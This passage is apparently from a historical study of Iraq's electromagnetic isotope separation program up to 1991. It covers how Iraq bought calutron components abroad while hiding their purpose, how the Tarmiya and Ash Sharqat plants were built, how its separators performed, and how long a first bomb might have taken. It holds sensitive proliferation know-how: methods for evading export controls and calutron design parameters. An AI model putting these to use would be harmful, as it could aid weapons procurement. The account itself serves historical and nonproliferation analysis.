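| High-voltage power supplies | Almost 1,500 | About 40 | Germany, Denmark, Italy, United States | Radio-frequency equipment and testing (one order) | Iraqis feared that large orders would alert governments |
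| Vacuum diffusion pumps | No figure | All of them | Germany, Switzerland, Japan | Not recorded | Iraqis expected none |
| Graphite | No figure | No figure | France, Britain | Not recorded | None; Iraq avoided the grade that needed a permit |
| Supports for coils and magnets | No figure | About 330 rough-machined pieces | Poland, China | Not recorded | None recorded |
| Ion source and collector parts | No figure | About 2,100 pieces | Italy | Not recorded | None recorded |

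### Iron, and one foundry's two orders

Soft iron magnetizes easily and loses its magnetism when the current stops. A calutron needs it for the poles on either side of the vacuum chamber and for the return irons, which carry the magnetic field back around the outside. Davis and Kay describe one finished magnet, found near Tarmiya, that was about 5.5 meters across and weighed over 50 tons with its coil. Tarmiya's 10,000 tonnes come to about 110 tonnes for each of 90 separators.

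Iraq was further from its goal than the import total suggests, because only 3,600 of the 5,600 imported tonnes were for Tarmiya. Iraq declared that it had made another 2,000 tonnes for the plant by 1991, so Tarmiya was still some 4,400 tonnes short when the war began.

Iraq meant to cast the rest at home. In 1988 a foreign contractor built a foundry at the Nassr General Establishment, a state arms manufacturer, that could cast large pieces of soft iron. But the contract did not cover the know-how for making iron good enough for calutrons, and the foundry could not make it until June 1990. If that date and the 2,000 tonnes are both right, the foundry averaged nearly 300 tonnes a month until the air war began in January 1991. At that rate it would have covered the shortfall in another 15 months, and Iraq would have had no further reason to order iron abroad.

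Until then Iraq depended on European foundries. The IAEA reconstructed Iraq's dealings with one of them, a large foundry in western Europe that the agency did not name. An Iraqi state enterprise ordered six iron pieces from the foundry, which made them and shipped them directly to Iraq. The IAEA calls the enterprise the State Electric Establishment, while Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks calls it the State Establishment for Electrical Industries.

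At about the same time, the foundry received an order for 28 large iron pieces from another European company. Six had exactly the same specifications as the six for the Iraqi enterprise. Twelve were halves of the same shape, cut along the horizontal axis, and would have made another six. The remaining ten were parts of return irons, some horizontal and some vertical. The foundry sent the pieces to a seaport in Germany, where they were redirected to their final destination.

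The inspectors concluded that the pieces were cores for the 1,200 mm magnets at Tarmiya. They could trace the work from casting to final machining because the foundry's management gave them the drawing it had used and they obtained the drawings for the machining done in Iraq. Al Radwan, a workshop of the state enterprise Auqba bin Nafi, did that machining, finishing some of the castings as solid cores and others as layered "sandwich" cores.

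The foundry's managers also told the inspectors that the European company, by then exposed as an intermediary, would have placed a larger order if the foundry could have met its schedule. The inspectors had seen so many such pieces in Iraq that they suspected other foundries had contracts too. The later count of six European suppliers supports their suspicion.

According to the IAEA, the foundry may have known that Iraq was the customer, but the pieces "provided no clue as to their intended use" before final machining. Davis and Kay agree that Iraq wrote its specifications for the rough castings to avoid suspicion. That seems right about the shape of the pieces, but the material revealed more. Customers order massive pieces of soft iron chiefly for electromagnets, and the second order included both cores and return irons, which make up most of a magnet except the coils. An engineer at the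 foundry could probably have worked out that someone was building several very large magnets, and that two customers with the same specifications were connected. The engineer would have had to know about calutrons to connect the magnets with uranium.

The program kept its purpose from Iraqis as well. Officials told United Nations inspectors that the people who brought work to Al Radwan turned up with specifications and took everything away when the job was done. Managers at other Iraqi enterprises told similar stories, and one said that the visitors had not identified themselves. The managers had good reason to claim ignorance to the inspectors, so their agreement is not strong evidence. But their accounts fit how the program treated foreign contractors, including the Yugoslav firm that built Tarmiya.

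Iraq also ordered smaller parts abroad when its own workshops could not keep up. It asked Metal Export of Poland to rough-machine about 100 pieces for holding the coils and magnets, and a Chinese firm, China Wanbeo Engineering, provided about 230 more. An Italian firm that Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks calls Reno Beradi produced about 2,100 pieces for ion sources, where the beam starts, and graphite collectors, where it lands. The Italian order was the most revealing of the three because it covered parts from inside the machine. The website does not record what Iraq told the firm about them.

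### Copper, pumps and graphite

The magnet coils required hollow copper conductor, a copper bar with a central channel for cooling water. Iraq had not learned to make it by 1991. The Finnish firm Outokumpu supplied about 800 tonnes between 1983 and 1990. By August 1990, when the United Nations imposed an embargo over the invasion of Kuwait, Iraq had ordered 600 tonnes for the R120 and R60 separators and received about 540, nearly enough for all of Tarmiya.

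Iraqi officials later said that these orders had worried them because the conductor was so specialized. Yet Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks names only one supplier, Outokumpu, over about seven years. Splitting the orders among several firms would have made each one smaller, but Iraq would have had to explain the same unusual product to every firm. Outokumpu is not known to have voiced any suspicion about where the copper was going.

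The Iraqis worried less about pumps. Calutrons use diffusion pumps, which sweep the last traces of gas out of a chamber with jets of vapor (they are unrelated to gaseous diffusion). Iraq bought them from Leybold-Heraeus in Germany, Balzers in Switzerland and Osaka in Japan. Iraqi experts said they could have built such pumps themselves but saw no need, because they believed, correctly, that they could buy enough for Tarmiya without arousing suspicion.

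The pumps also needed liquid nitrogen. In 1988 and 1989, Iraq built a plant called Al Amil to produce it, about six kilometers west of Tarmiya, with the help of a foreign firm. The IAEA learned of the plant from information it collected in Baghdad during the sixth inspection. When inspectors arrived in November 1991, the plant was still running at full output. It no longer had calutrons to supply, and its managers had found other customers for the nitrogen.

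Khidhir Hamza, a former weapons scientist whose testimony Albright and O'Neill collected and partly doubted, said the program had trouble getting a good enough vacuum. It looked for help at accelerator centers, where people worked on the same problem, and at firms that made flanges and leak detectors. Hamza said such companies were also a good source of technical reports.

Graphite is the one case in which a control list clearly changed what Iraq bought. The collectors that catch the separated isotopes in a calutron use a considerable amount of it. Firms needed a permit to export nuclear-grade graphite, a very pure form that some reactors use to slow down neutrons. Iraq instead bought the next best grade, which required no permit, from Le Carbone in France and from David Hart Ltd and Berrow Hill in Britain. It tried to make its own graphite in 1988, with poor results, and gave up in 1989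 because it could easily buy what it needed. The control had been written with reactors in mind, and a calutron does not depend on how well its graphite lets neutrons pass, so as far as the record goes, Iraq lost little by using the lower grade.

### Power supplies, and the Voltronics contract

Iraq bought nearly all of its copper conductor and all of its pumps abroad. Tarmiya also needed almost 1,500 power supplies for its 90 separators, about 17 per machine, but Iraq imported fewer than 3 percent of them. Few companies make high-voltage supplies of this kind, and senior Iraqi officials said they feared that buying large numbers from one or even a few of these companies would alert the governments of the supplier countries.

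The Iraqis bought about 40 units for the R120 separators, in small lots, from seven firms: Bruker and Heinzinger in Germany, Danfysik in Denmark, OCEM in Italy, and Universal Voltronics, ELMA and Hipotronics in the United States. They prepared a cover story for the purchases, took several of the units apart and built copies.

Iraq still needed imports to make its copies. When an interviewer asked Jafar if Iraq could make power supplies from scratch, he said it "needed a large scratch," meaning that most of the subcomponents had to come from abroad. But the Iraqis found that these parts, even the critical vacuum tubes, were neither expensive nor hard to get. If a part was hard to get, they redesigned the copy around a simpler one. In effect, they had replaced an order for 1,500 conspicuous machines with many orders for electrical parts that would attract no attention.

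The best-documented purchase was from Universal Voltronics. In December 1988 a Dr. Farouk, who said he was the general director of Iraq's General Directorate for Industrial Supply, agreed to buy six power supplies. The contract, worth about $1 million, also covered spare parts, other electrical components and two weeks of training for up to three Iraqi engineers. The Rasheed Bank in Baghdad paid by an irrevocable letter of credit to the Irving Trust Company in New York, and Universal Voltronics apparently delivered all six units in 1989.

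The directorate certified in an official end-use statement that the equipment would be used to develop radio-frequency generators and heating equipment, and to test various components at high voltage. Voltronics accepted the statement as consistent with the general specifications of the power supplies. But five of the six power supplies had the voltage stability that EMIS requires.

A calutron's accelerating voltage must be stable because it affects the radius of an ion's path in the same way as the ion's mass. In a machine with a radius of 1,200 mm, a voltage error of 1.26 percent shifts the beam by about 15 mm, the full distance between the two isotopes, so uranium-238 lands where uranium-235 should. An error of 0.1 percent shifts it by 1.2 mm. A calutron's power supply therefore has to keep its voltage within a small fraction of a percent for as long as the machine runs, whereas an industrial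 radio-frequency heater can tolerate far more variation.

A skeptical engineer at Voltronics might therefore have asked why a customer for heating equipment wanted such a steady voltage. The customer could have answered that the statement also mentioned high-voltage testing, which can require a stable supply, as can work with accelerators and electron microscopes. The specification was a reason to ask, but it was far from proof of anything.

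The six power supplies mattered more than their number suggests because engineers copied them for Iraq's EMIS program. A senior official later called them "very useful ones." A licensing officer who looked at the contract would have seen an order for six, far too few for an enrichment plant, and nothing to show that Iraq needed almost 1,500.

Copying may also have saved money. At the contract price, 1,500 power supplies would have cost about $250 million, more than twice the roughly $100 million Iraq agreed to pay to build Tarmiya. The comparison is rough, because the contract price included training and spares, and a large order would have earned a discount. The Iraqi officials gave secrecy as their only reason.

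### State enterprises, intermediaries and front companies

The IAEA reported in December 1991 that Iraq's atomic energy commission had used other state establishments as its buyers and contractors. It ordered directly from foreign manufacturers and through foreign intermediaries, sometimes requesting several pieces of the same equipment, and finished some items in Iraq. The foundry's two orders fit all of this, which is presumably why the inspectors chose them as their example.

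The Iraqi buyers in the two best-documented calutron purchases were parts of the state, although people often describe such networks as front companies. The electrical enterprise that ordered the iron was a state establishment, and the directorate that signed the Voltronics contract appeared as part of the Ministry of Industry. Both served as fronts by buying under their own names for a hidden user. Iraq did not need to invent a company because the government owned much of the country's industry and could order from foreign suppliers in the name of whichever enterprise suited the purchase.

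According to *Illicit Procurement Infrastructure*, another page on the ISIS website exportcontrols.info, Iraq's nuclear weapons program assigned its own people to several state bodies, most of them with names that suggested civilian industry. Iraq called these arrangements procurement channels and chose among them according to the item it wanted.

Some of the state bodies also did real industrial work, which made good cover. Auqba bin Nafi's workshops machined calutron parts, but the enterprise also assembled machine tools under license from a west European company, repaired tanks and made parts for hydroelectric power stations. A supplier who checked on such a customer would have found an engineering enterprise with good reason to own a large lathe. An electrical manufacturer might well want magnetic iron.

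The European company that ordered the 28 pieces was an intermediary. The IAEA reported nothing to suggest that Iraq owned it, and did not say how much the company knew. The company was useful to Iraq because the foundry's paperwork for that order would have named a European customer and a German port, so anyone who added up the foundry's sales to Iraq would have counted six pieces instead of 34.

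Iraq had front companies, but they mostly served parts of the weapons program other than the calutron effort. In the late 1980s the centrifuge team set up three trading companies in Iraq and staffed them with its own people. Anees Mansour Wadi, co-director of a London firm called Meed International, established a series of front companies around Europe. According to Hamza's account in Albright and O'Neill, these companies posed as the end users for an order of books, journals and reports worth several million dollars, then shipped the publications to Baghdad for the weapons program as ordinary air freight. Hamza's examples mostly concern explosives and high-speed photography, and he does not mention any calutron hardware.

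The intelligence service also bought for the program. Iraq at first denied this, according to the United Nations (1997), but when inspectors produced copies of Iraq's own documents, its representative said the service had handled only a very small part of PC-3's purchasing. Some of its purchases were books, manuals and unclassified government reports. These were harmless in themselves, but Iraq worried that asking for them would attract attention, and the service hid the buyer's identity from the seller.

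Iraq's plan to open front offices abroad came too late to matter. As Western governments tightened their controls in the late 1980s, PC-3 and the intelligence service formed a joint committee to find new ways to buy advanced materials. In late July 1990 its members were still debating where to put the offices. The intelligence representative suggested southeast Asia, Argentina or Brazil, while the PC-3 representative preferred an industrialized European country. According to exportcontrols.info, they planned to work through people who were not Iraqis and did not know they were buying for Iraq, starting with ordinary goods and moving to sensitive ones over several months. Iraq invaded Kuwait days later, by which time the calutron program had already bought thousands of tonnes of metal without using these methods.

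### Splitting the list

A buyer who wants magnet iron, hollow conductor, vacuum pumps and stable high-voltage supplies together is probably building some kind of beam machine, and the quantities suggest its size. Iraq tried to keep anyone from seeing the full list of what it was buying.

Hamza said that the chairman of the atomic energy commission would ask him what he needed, then split the list among various ministries so that no one could trace it back to the commission. The program also avoided ordering two or three related items from the same company. The IAEA's foundry case broadly supports this account, since the orders came from an electrical enterprise and a foreign firm. But it also shows that the method could fail, because two orders meant to look unrelated reached the same foundry with identical specifications for six of the pieces.

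The central purchasing office also broke up projects' purchasing lists and mixed the items together. The new lists bore no resemblance to the originals, because each one covered several unrelated projects and included only some of the parts for each project. According to exportcontrols.info, this was a defense against foreign intelligence agencies, which search export data for patterns that might point to a secret technical project.

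An internal memorandum, apparently from about 1986, announced a lecture for staff on how to disguise purchases abroad. exportcontrols.info places it in the Office of Studies and Development, which then housed most of the nuclear weapons program.

Hamza said that Iraq also divided up design work, buying professional magnet-design packages from two companies that had designed magnets for CERN, one Swedish and one German. He said Jafar told him that the two contracts together would produce a magnet for EMIS, but neither would alone. Hamza could not remember the companies' names and gave no date, and nothing else supports his account. If he is right, each firm could have studied its own contract carefully without recognizing that the work was for EMIS.

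Iraq acquired some technical knowledge for almost nothing. In 1984 an Iraqi agent named Saleh borrowed a student's identity card at the University of Wisconsin and photocopied some 300 reports on magnets, ion sources, vacuum technology and other subjects. Hamza said the Iraqis chose Wisconsin because its library was good, out of the way and less closely guarded than MIT's or the Library of Congress. Any student could read the documents, so the only risk was that someone would notice Iraq's interest in them.

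At the end of the decade, Hamza says, Iraq tried to buy an accelerator from the Soviet Union, partly to get the scientists who would come with it. The Soviet scientists were eager for the work and offered to lower the price if Iraq took on more of them. They would have worked only on the accelerator, while the Iraqis asked them about calutron problems disguised as accelerator problems. Iraq had prepared the same cover story in the 1970s, when it first looked for ion sources.

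Cover stories worked less well for more specialized goods. In August 1987 Hamza took a delegation to Germany to buy equipment for casting and machining uranium metal into bomb parts. His aides told representatives of two firms, Degussa and Leybold, that they wanted to process tungsten. According to Hamza's trip report, which Iraq gave to the IAEA in 1995, the representatives said openly that they knew the equipment was not for peaceful purposes, and even helped find covers for some of it. Albright writes that Hamza's superiors were upset that the Germans had seen through the story. Iraq turned down the offer, partly because it feared that foreign contractors would learn where the site was.

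That episode is not about calutrons, but it gives some idea of what their suppliers might have noticed. An experienced engineer could tell what a vacuum furnace with the right accessories was for, whatever the customer said, but could not tell what a disc of rough iron was for. Leybold, as Leybold-Heraeus, is also listed among the makers of the calutron program's vacuum pumps. Nothing published indicates that anyone at the firm connected the pumps with what its representatives had concluded in 1987.

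### Asking Brazil for enriched uranium

Iraq had no industrial cover story for one item it wanted, low-enriched uranium (LEU) to feed its separators. Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks puts Tarmiya's planned output at 10 to 15 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year from natural uranium, and at 40 to 50 kg from LEU. LEU would also have given Iraq enough weapons-grade uranium for its first bomb considerably sooner.

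Iraq had hoped to make this feed itself. But it ended its gaseous diffusion work in 1989, having got no further than qualifying a single barrier, according to the Wisconsin Project. It was also developing chemical enrichment to supply the separators. That work was still at laboratory scale, although Iraq had begun buying components for a pilot plant that would make four metric tons a year of uranium enriched to only 1 or 1.2 percent.

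According to Iraq, it asked Brazil for about five tonnes of low-enriched uranium that was not under IAEA safeguards in December 1989 or January 1990. Jafar's 1981 strategy had called for a diffusion plant to produce about the same amount each year. The similar amounts and the timing suggest, but do not prove, that Iraq was trying to buy what it had just failed to make.

Brazil was a natural choice as a supplier of LEU because it had acquired many tonnes of unsafeguarded LEU from China and had done secret nuclear business with Iraq before. During the 1980s, Brazil supplied Iraq with sensitive equipment and technology for processing uranium. Iraq also declared 27 tonnes of Brazilian uranium dioxide to the inspectors in July 1991. It had converted some of it at Tuwaitha into uranium tetrachloride, the compound it fed to its calutrons.

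Brazil declined the request. *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* describes the refusal as believable, because Brazil was undergoing dramatic political change and trying to improve its reputation abroad. It expresses less confidence that this was Iraq's only attempt. China had supplied unsafeguarded LEU to several countries in the 1980s, but Iraq said it never approached China directly. Iraq also said it had originally planned for Brazil to act as its agent and obtain LEU from other sources, which almost certainly meant China, but had never carried out the plan. Both statements are hard to check, because a government that had sold uranium to Iraq would have been unlikely to volunteer the records.

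Whoever received the request in Brazil had more reason for suspicion than any of the European firms. Iraq had no nuclear power station, and its research reactors at Tuwaitha ran on highly enriched fuel, so five tonnes of low-enriched uranium had no obvious civilian use there. An official who asked why Iraq wanted it might well have thought of further enrichment, but would have had no particular reason to think of calutrons, because centrifuges can also enrich it.

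## The plants at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat, 1986-1991

Tarmiya lies on the Tigris about 45 km north of Baghdad. The Yugoslav state company that designed and built the plant there knew far more about it than any supplier of parts did. It knew the floor plans and the power supply, but still did not work out what the plant was for.

### A contractor that asked few questions

The company was FDSP-FAKOM (FDSP stands for Federal Directorate of Supply and Procurement), which specialized in civil engineering for arms factories and had often worked for Iraq's military industries. According to *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*, the Iraqi state enterprise Auqba bin Nafi hired it in 1986 to work on Project 946 for over $100 million, and the work ran from September 1986 to September 1990. Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*,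 cites an Iraqi document that dates the contract to April 1987 and puts it at about $110 million. Both dates could be right if FDSP began the design before signing the construction contract. Iraq set aside another $55 million for the power supply station and for buildings to recover uranium from used calutron parts.

Auqba bin Nafi told FDSP that Tarmiya would make heavy military equipment, in large workshops with heavy machine tools that needed a lot of electricity. This explained the size of the halls and the power supply, which a builder could not miss. FDSP's engineers drew up the designs at the Iraqi enterprise's headquarters, under its supervision, and the designs never left the premises. If a Yugoslav asked what a building was for, an Iraqi would call it a "technological hall" or something just as vague. Iraqi officials said that the company seldom asked and seemed to have a policy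 against asking.

At first, the nuclear program kept its own people away from FDSP. It assigned an engineer to Auqba bin Nafi, and he worked through a senior engineer there who dealt with the Yugoslavs. FDSP's staff noticed that this supervisor often needed someone else's input on technical matters and decisions. They wrongly concluded that another company, probably from western Europe, was supplying the technology for Tarmiya. Later, to save time, the program's engineer posed as the newly appointed supervisor and dealt with FDSP himself.

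FDSP handed over the buildings in groups, and its staff could not enter them afterward, so they never saw a separator. Its subcontractor EMO-OHRID installed electrical equipment from Yugoslavia, other European countries and the United States. Siemens of Germany was a major supplier.

Parts of the site did not fit the cover story of a factory for heavy military equipment. Davis and Kay found that several major buildings had been designed for chemical processing, with massive air filtration to stop fine particles from escaping, which such a factory has little obvious need for. FDSP may have built only the shells, but filtration on that scale would have been hard to leave out of the plans. Almost all the buildings were finished by the time the embargo ended FDSP's work in September 1990.

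### What an observer could see

The site covered about 800,000 square meters. Its main process hall measured 80 by 120 meters and stood between two transformer buildings. Each transformer building had 64 doors, each with a 1 MW transformer behind it, for a total of about 130 MW in the two buildings. A smaller hall, meant for the second enrichment stage, had its own building with 25 transformers of 1 to 2 MW. Underground cables connected the main transformer buildings to a 175 MW substation.

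The beams of all 70 first-stage separators would have drawn only about 1.5 MW of this. Most of the rest was presumably for the magnets, pumps and other equipment, with some spare capacity. Davis and Kay write that the amount of power, the layout of the hall and the supporting utilities suggested an EMIS plant, but inspectors had walked through the building by then.

Iraq supplied Tarmiya with electricity through an underground 30-kilovolt line from a major substation several kilometers away. Albright writes that Iraq buried the line to conceal how much power the site consumed. An observer could have roughly estimated the load from overhead lines. The transformer buildings still stood in the open, but a heavy engineering works would also have needed a good deal of power.

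Tarmiya had no air defenses, which was surprising for a government that had lost its reactor to an air raid in 1981. It also lacked the multiple outer fences that might have marked it as a sensitive site. Inspectors later discovered that the entire surrounding area was a military exclusion zone, which let Iraq keep people away without conspicuous security around the buildings.

### The copy at Ash Sharqat

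In late 1987 Iraq decided to build a second plant at Ash Sharqat, which Albright places about 200 km northwest of Baghdad. An Iraqi team adapted the Tarmiya designs, and Al Fao, a military construction company, handled the construction. The terrain forced Al Fao to spread the buildings over three widely separated subsites. Because Ash Sharqat was so isolated, Iraq built a housing complex for the workers about 18 km away.

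Iraq told the United Nations in 1991 that Ash Sharqat was originally a replacement site for Tarmiya, and that a second plant could double its annual output of HEU. Using only Iraqi builders made it more likely that one plant would stay secret if an enemy found the other. Reusing the designs made this less likely, because anyone who recognized Tarmiya as important could look for the same buildings elsewhere, as happened during the war.

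The first plan, from late 1988 or early 1989, was to equip half of Tarmiya, then half of Ash Sharqat, and then complete each in turn. In early 1990 Iraq decided to finish Tarmiya first and let work at Ash Sharqat proceed slowly. Officials told inspectors that running two installations at once would have been too difficult. Housing was scarce at Ash Sharqat, and Tarmiya was already short of trained staff.

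Construction at Ash Sharqat was 80 to 90 percent complete when the bombing began. In its consolidated report to the Security Council, the IAEA (1997) found no indication that Iraq had ever installed EMIS equipment there. Once finished, the plant would have stood empty until the mid-1990s.

### From the R40 to the R120

Iraq developed its separators at Tuwaitha and named them after their beam radius in centimeters. Albright reports that the Iraqis called them "Baghdadtrons." Most of the figures in this table come from his account.

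| Separator | Site | Ion sources | Design current per source | Design enrichment | Result by the end of 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R40 | Tuwaitha | 1 | About 1 mA | Not known | First separated uranium in January 1986 |
| R100 | Tuwaitha | 1 or 2 | 80-120 mA | 12% | Three built; product usually below 8% |
| R50 | Tuwaitha | 1 | 25-40 mA | 80%, from 12% feed | 7.3 grams of HEU, from natural uranium |
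| R120 | Tarmiya | 4 | 150 mA | 18% | Eight installed; product averaged 3-4% |
| R60 | Tarmiya | 2 | 50-100 mA | 93%, from 18% feed | None installed |

The R40 was a scaled-down test machine. Iraq originally planned to pair an R100 with an R50 in a unit that would turn natural uranium into highly enriched uranium. It later chose two separate stages, in which a breakdown in one machine would not stop the others. The three R100s and the R50 began enriching uranium in the spring of 1988.

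The R50 produced all of the program's HEU in 1989. Its operators sharply increased the separation between the isotopes, which limited output to minute amounts. Hamza said this was a trick to answer growing criticism of Jafar's delays. Iraqi production records show one burst of HEU and none afterward, which is consistent with his explanation.

Iraq's magnets were more advanced than those of the 1940s. In a uniform field, ions that leave the source at slightly different angles come back together after half a turn, but nothing corrects those that drift toward the magnet poles. A field that weakens with distance from the center can correct both. If its strength is proportional to *r*⁻ⁿ, where *r* is that distance, the ions refocus in the plane of their orbit after an angle of 180°/√(1 − *n*). This angle is 180° in a uniform field (*n* = 0) and 255° when *n* = ½, at which value the ions that drift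 toward the poles also refocus after the same angle.

Iraq shaped its iron poles as flat cones, so that the gap between them widened and the field weakened toward the edge. Erkman and colleagues estimate from engineering drawings and photographs that the R120 had an *n* of about ¼ and a focusing angle of about 210 degrees. Such a field also increases the separation between the isotopes by a factor of 1/(1 − *n*), from 15 mm to 20 mm for a radius of 1,200 mm.

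The designers could have reached *n* = ½ by placing the magnets closer together, but each chamber would then have had room for only one or two beams. They chose chambers about 90 cm wide, which could hold several sources side by side, and accepted a less pure product. The separators were to stand in two lines of 35, with magnets between neighboring chambers and iron plates at the ends to complete the magnetic circuit. This layout was much like a racetrack at Oak Ridge. The R60 was half the size and had a narrower chamber. Erkman and colleagues think it most likely used the full 255-degree method.

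### What modern controls could improve

The Iraqis used "availability" to mean the share of each run that a separator spent collecting uranium rather than starting up or shutting down. The figure excluded the time between runs, when staff opened the machine and replaced its parts.

Davis and Kay write that Iraq added microprocessors, fiber optics and computer-assisted manufacturing controls to make the separators more precise and reliable. Electronic controls can respond quickly when a beam becomes unstable. Optical fiber doesn't conduct electricity, so it can carry signals to equipment held at 35,000 volts. The Iraqis also hoped that computers would reduce the number of operators.

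Other improvements were meant to shorten the time between runs. Iraq made stainless steel liners and collectors that staff could replace quickly, as a 1992 article by Albright and the journalist Mark Hibbs reported. *Iraqi Nuclear Abstracts*, from the weapons proliferation research center CNS, summarizes the article. At Tarmiya, staff used bar codes and a computer inventory to order spare parts.

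Davis and Kay write that these measures raised the machines' operating time to more than 50 percent. That seems to be the design figure, since they report only 15 to 25 percent for one of the separators at Tarmiya. The R100s at Tuwaitha averaged about 35 percent in November 1990, one of their best months. Short circuits in the ion source and other faults ended 12 of their 26 runs that month before any uranium could be collected.

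Even the 35 percent availability figure overstated the machines' performance, because a machine counted as available while collecting at a fraction of its design current. Albright calculated from the program's monthly reports that the three R100s produced 44 grams in November, equal to 19 percent of a month's output at full current. The average for 1990 was 15 percent. Better controls could save time and steady the beam, but the program still needed reliable ion sources.

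### Tarmiya in January 1991

Under the 1988-89 schedule, Tarmiya should have had 24 R120 separators by December 1990 and all 70 by February 1993. Iraq had installed eight by September 1990. Davis and Kay write that another 17 were being assembled when the war began, but the IAEA says that only preparatory work on installing them had started. Iraq began work on installing the first five R60s in November 1990, when some of their major components did not yet exist.

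The eight R120s were at different stages of development, and the IAEA describes them as only partly in service. The ion sources in one separator were approaching 100 milliamperes and were available 15 to 25 percent of the time, while the design called for 150 milliamperes and 55 percent. Albright found that a separator's four sources together rarely exceeded 400 milliamperes in 1990, instead of the planned 600. He blames unreliable ion sources and badly made parts for the liners and vacuum chambers, but Davis and Kay judged the equipment to be of the highest standard. Iraq may have designed the equipment better than it built it, or the inspectors may have seen the better pieces.

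In November 1990, Tarmiya's best month, its eight machines made about 150 grams of uranium enriched to 4 percent. They were designed to make some 640 grams at 18 percent. Measured by uranium-235 content, output was about 5 percent of the target. The IAEA puts Tarmiya's performance at 20 percent of design capacity, but it applies that figure to mass and enrichment separately. Multiplying the two gives 4 percent, which is close to the 5 percent from Albright's figures.

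Iraq first declared that Tarmiya had produced about 600 grams of low-enriched uranium, then revised the total to 685 grams. Albright puts the average enrichment at 4 percent and the IAEA puts it at 3 percent. At either level, the material contained less than 30 grams of uranium-235, compared with about 14 kg in 15 kg of weapons-grade uranium. According to Iraq, the machines stopped on December 15, 1990, a month before the air war, and bomb damage prevented a restart.

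### Ten kilograms a year, or thirty

Davis and Kay estimate that Tarmiya could have produced 15 to 30 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year. *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* gives a lower range of 10 to 15 kg a year from natural uranium.

The lower range follows from the design. With 280 sources running at full current and 55 percent availability, the 70 R120s would have collected about 13 kg of uranium-235 a year before losses. Iraq told the United Nations that the 70 machines would produce 102 kg of uranium enriched to 12 percent, containing 12.2 kg of uranium-235. Erkman and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum of about 14 kg.

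A higher output requires more running time, more current or enriched feed. If all 280 sources had run continuously, they would have collected about 23 kg of uranium-235, enough for 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium. The plants therefore could not have reached the top of Davis and Kay's range with natural uranium at the design current. Albright explains that inspectors who expected more than 20 kg had assumed an availability near 100 percent, partly because Iraqis told them in 1991 that they planned to change parts faster. But Jafar told Albright in 1996 that, after reaching 55 percent, he would have worked on ion sources, currents and collection instead.

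The inspectors also made their first estimates before they understood what Iraq meant by "availability." They took the 35 percent that Iraq declared for the R100s as the share of time these machines ran at full design output, and Jafar led them to believe that Iraq had solved many of the startup and operating problems. The monthly reports that Albright later analyzed are better evidence because engineers wrote them for use inside the program.

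Uranium supply was probably not the main obstacle. An IAEA inspection report that the United Nations circulated in 1991 found that Iraq could generally have made enough uranium tetrachloride to feed Tarmiya at full capacity. Most of the uncertainty comes from the separators.

The IAEA was fairly optimistic. It judged the output at Tarmiya consistent with bringing new machines into service, and counted EMIS among the areas where Iraq was close to success or well advanced. But the R100s had the same kinds of trouble in their third year. Together they had four sources, the same number as one R120, and collected about 25 grams of uranium-235 in 1990. Seventy R120s performing at that level would have collected less than 2 kg a year, at an enrichment far too low for the planned second stage.

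The design figures were achievable in principle. Iraq's target for beam current matched the average of the wartime American machines, and Albright expects that Iraq could have solved its problems with enough time and money. But installing the remaining separators on schedule would not have been enough to produce 15 kg a year. An output of a few kilograms in the first years seems more likely, with 10 to 15 kg possible later if the ion sources improved.

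### How long until a first bomb

Davis and Kay estimated that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb, or between mid-1992 and mid-1993 if counted from January 1991. Albright arrives at similar dates by taking the installation schedule, adding the known delays and assuming that every machine would work as designed. Iraq would then have produced its first 15 kg no earlier than the first half of 1992 with LEU feed, or mid-1993 with natural uranium. He thinks problems with the machines would probably have added at least a year or two.

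Iraq already had low-enriched uranium it could have used. A program study from September 1987 estimated that 1.7 metric tons of uranium enriched to 2.5 percent would let Tarmiya produce its first 15 kg by August 1991, about 17 months sooner than with natural uranium. The amount and enrichment almost exactly match a stock Iraq had bought from Italy in 1982. The study's author denied knowing where the material would come from. The Italian uranium was under IAEA safeguards, so taking it would have risked exposing the program, and the IAEA later found all of it still in the form Iraq had received.

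Some published estimates refer to a finished bomb rather than its material. The Federation of American Scientists' *Iraqi Nuclear Weapons* quotes an IAEA judgment that a device with Iraqi-made HEU would not have been ready before late 1992. It also reports that weapon designers from four nuclear powers, who met in April 1992, thought bottlenecks could have delayed a working bomb by at least three years. A 1989 Iraqi design called for 18 kg of weapons-grade uranium, more than Tarmiya was meant to produce in a year.

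The shortest estimates of how soon Iraq could have built a bomb assume it used research reactor fuel instead of uranium from calutrons. In mid-August 1990, after invading Kuwait, Iraq's leaders ordered a crash program to build one bomb within six months from the safeguarded highly enriched uranium in that fuel. By January 1991 the project was several months behind, and Albright considers a device unlikely before the summer or end of 1991. The IAEA took the attempt as a clear sign that Iraq's own enrichment was still far from production.

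## From the 1989 estimate to the discovery of 1991

In November 1989, the American intelligence agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal joint judgment, on when Iraq might have a nuclear weapon. At the time they knew of two nuclear sites in Iraq, neither of them Tarmiya. Iraq began installing separators at Tarmiya in January 1990, at a rate of about one a month, according to Davis and Kay.

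### What Washington expected in 1989

The Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee's *Talking points for briefing to House Energy and Commerce Committee* (1991) summarize this estimate, NIE 36-2. They are notes for a secret briefing on April 24, 1991, by the intelligence committee's chair, a Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) official. The intelligence committee drew on all the agencies to advise the director of central intelligence on foreign atomic programs.

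The estimate concluded that Iraq could probably develop a nuclear device by the mid-to-late 1990s with foreign technical help. The State Department's intelligence bureau and the Department of Energy, which owned the last of the wartime calutrons at Oak Ridge, dissented. They thought that even with such help Iraq could not have a device before the late 1990s. The notes also mention a scenario the agencies considered highly unlikely, in which a great deal of outside help and a secret supply of bomb-ready material would let Iraq build a weapon in two to four years.

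The two known sites were Tuwaitha and Al Qaim, a phosphate works that recovered uranium as a by-product. At Tuwaitha the committee listed the French and Soviet reactors, workshops for making fuel, radiochemistry laboratories and a possible plant for extracting plutonium. Iraq had also developed its calutrons there, so the agencies were watching the right place without knowing about them. IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha twice a year, but went only to the areas Iraq had declared. Thorne, who had served on the IAEA Action Team, estimates in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992) that these areas covered little more than a quarter of the site.

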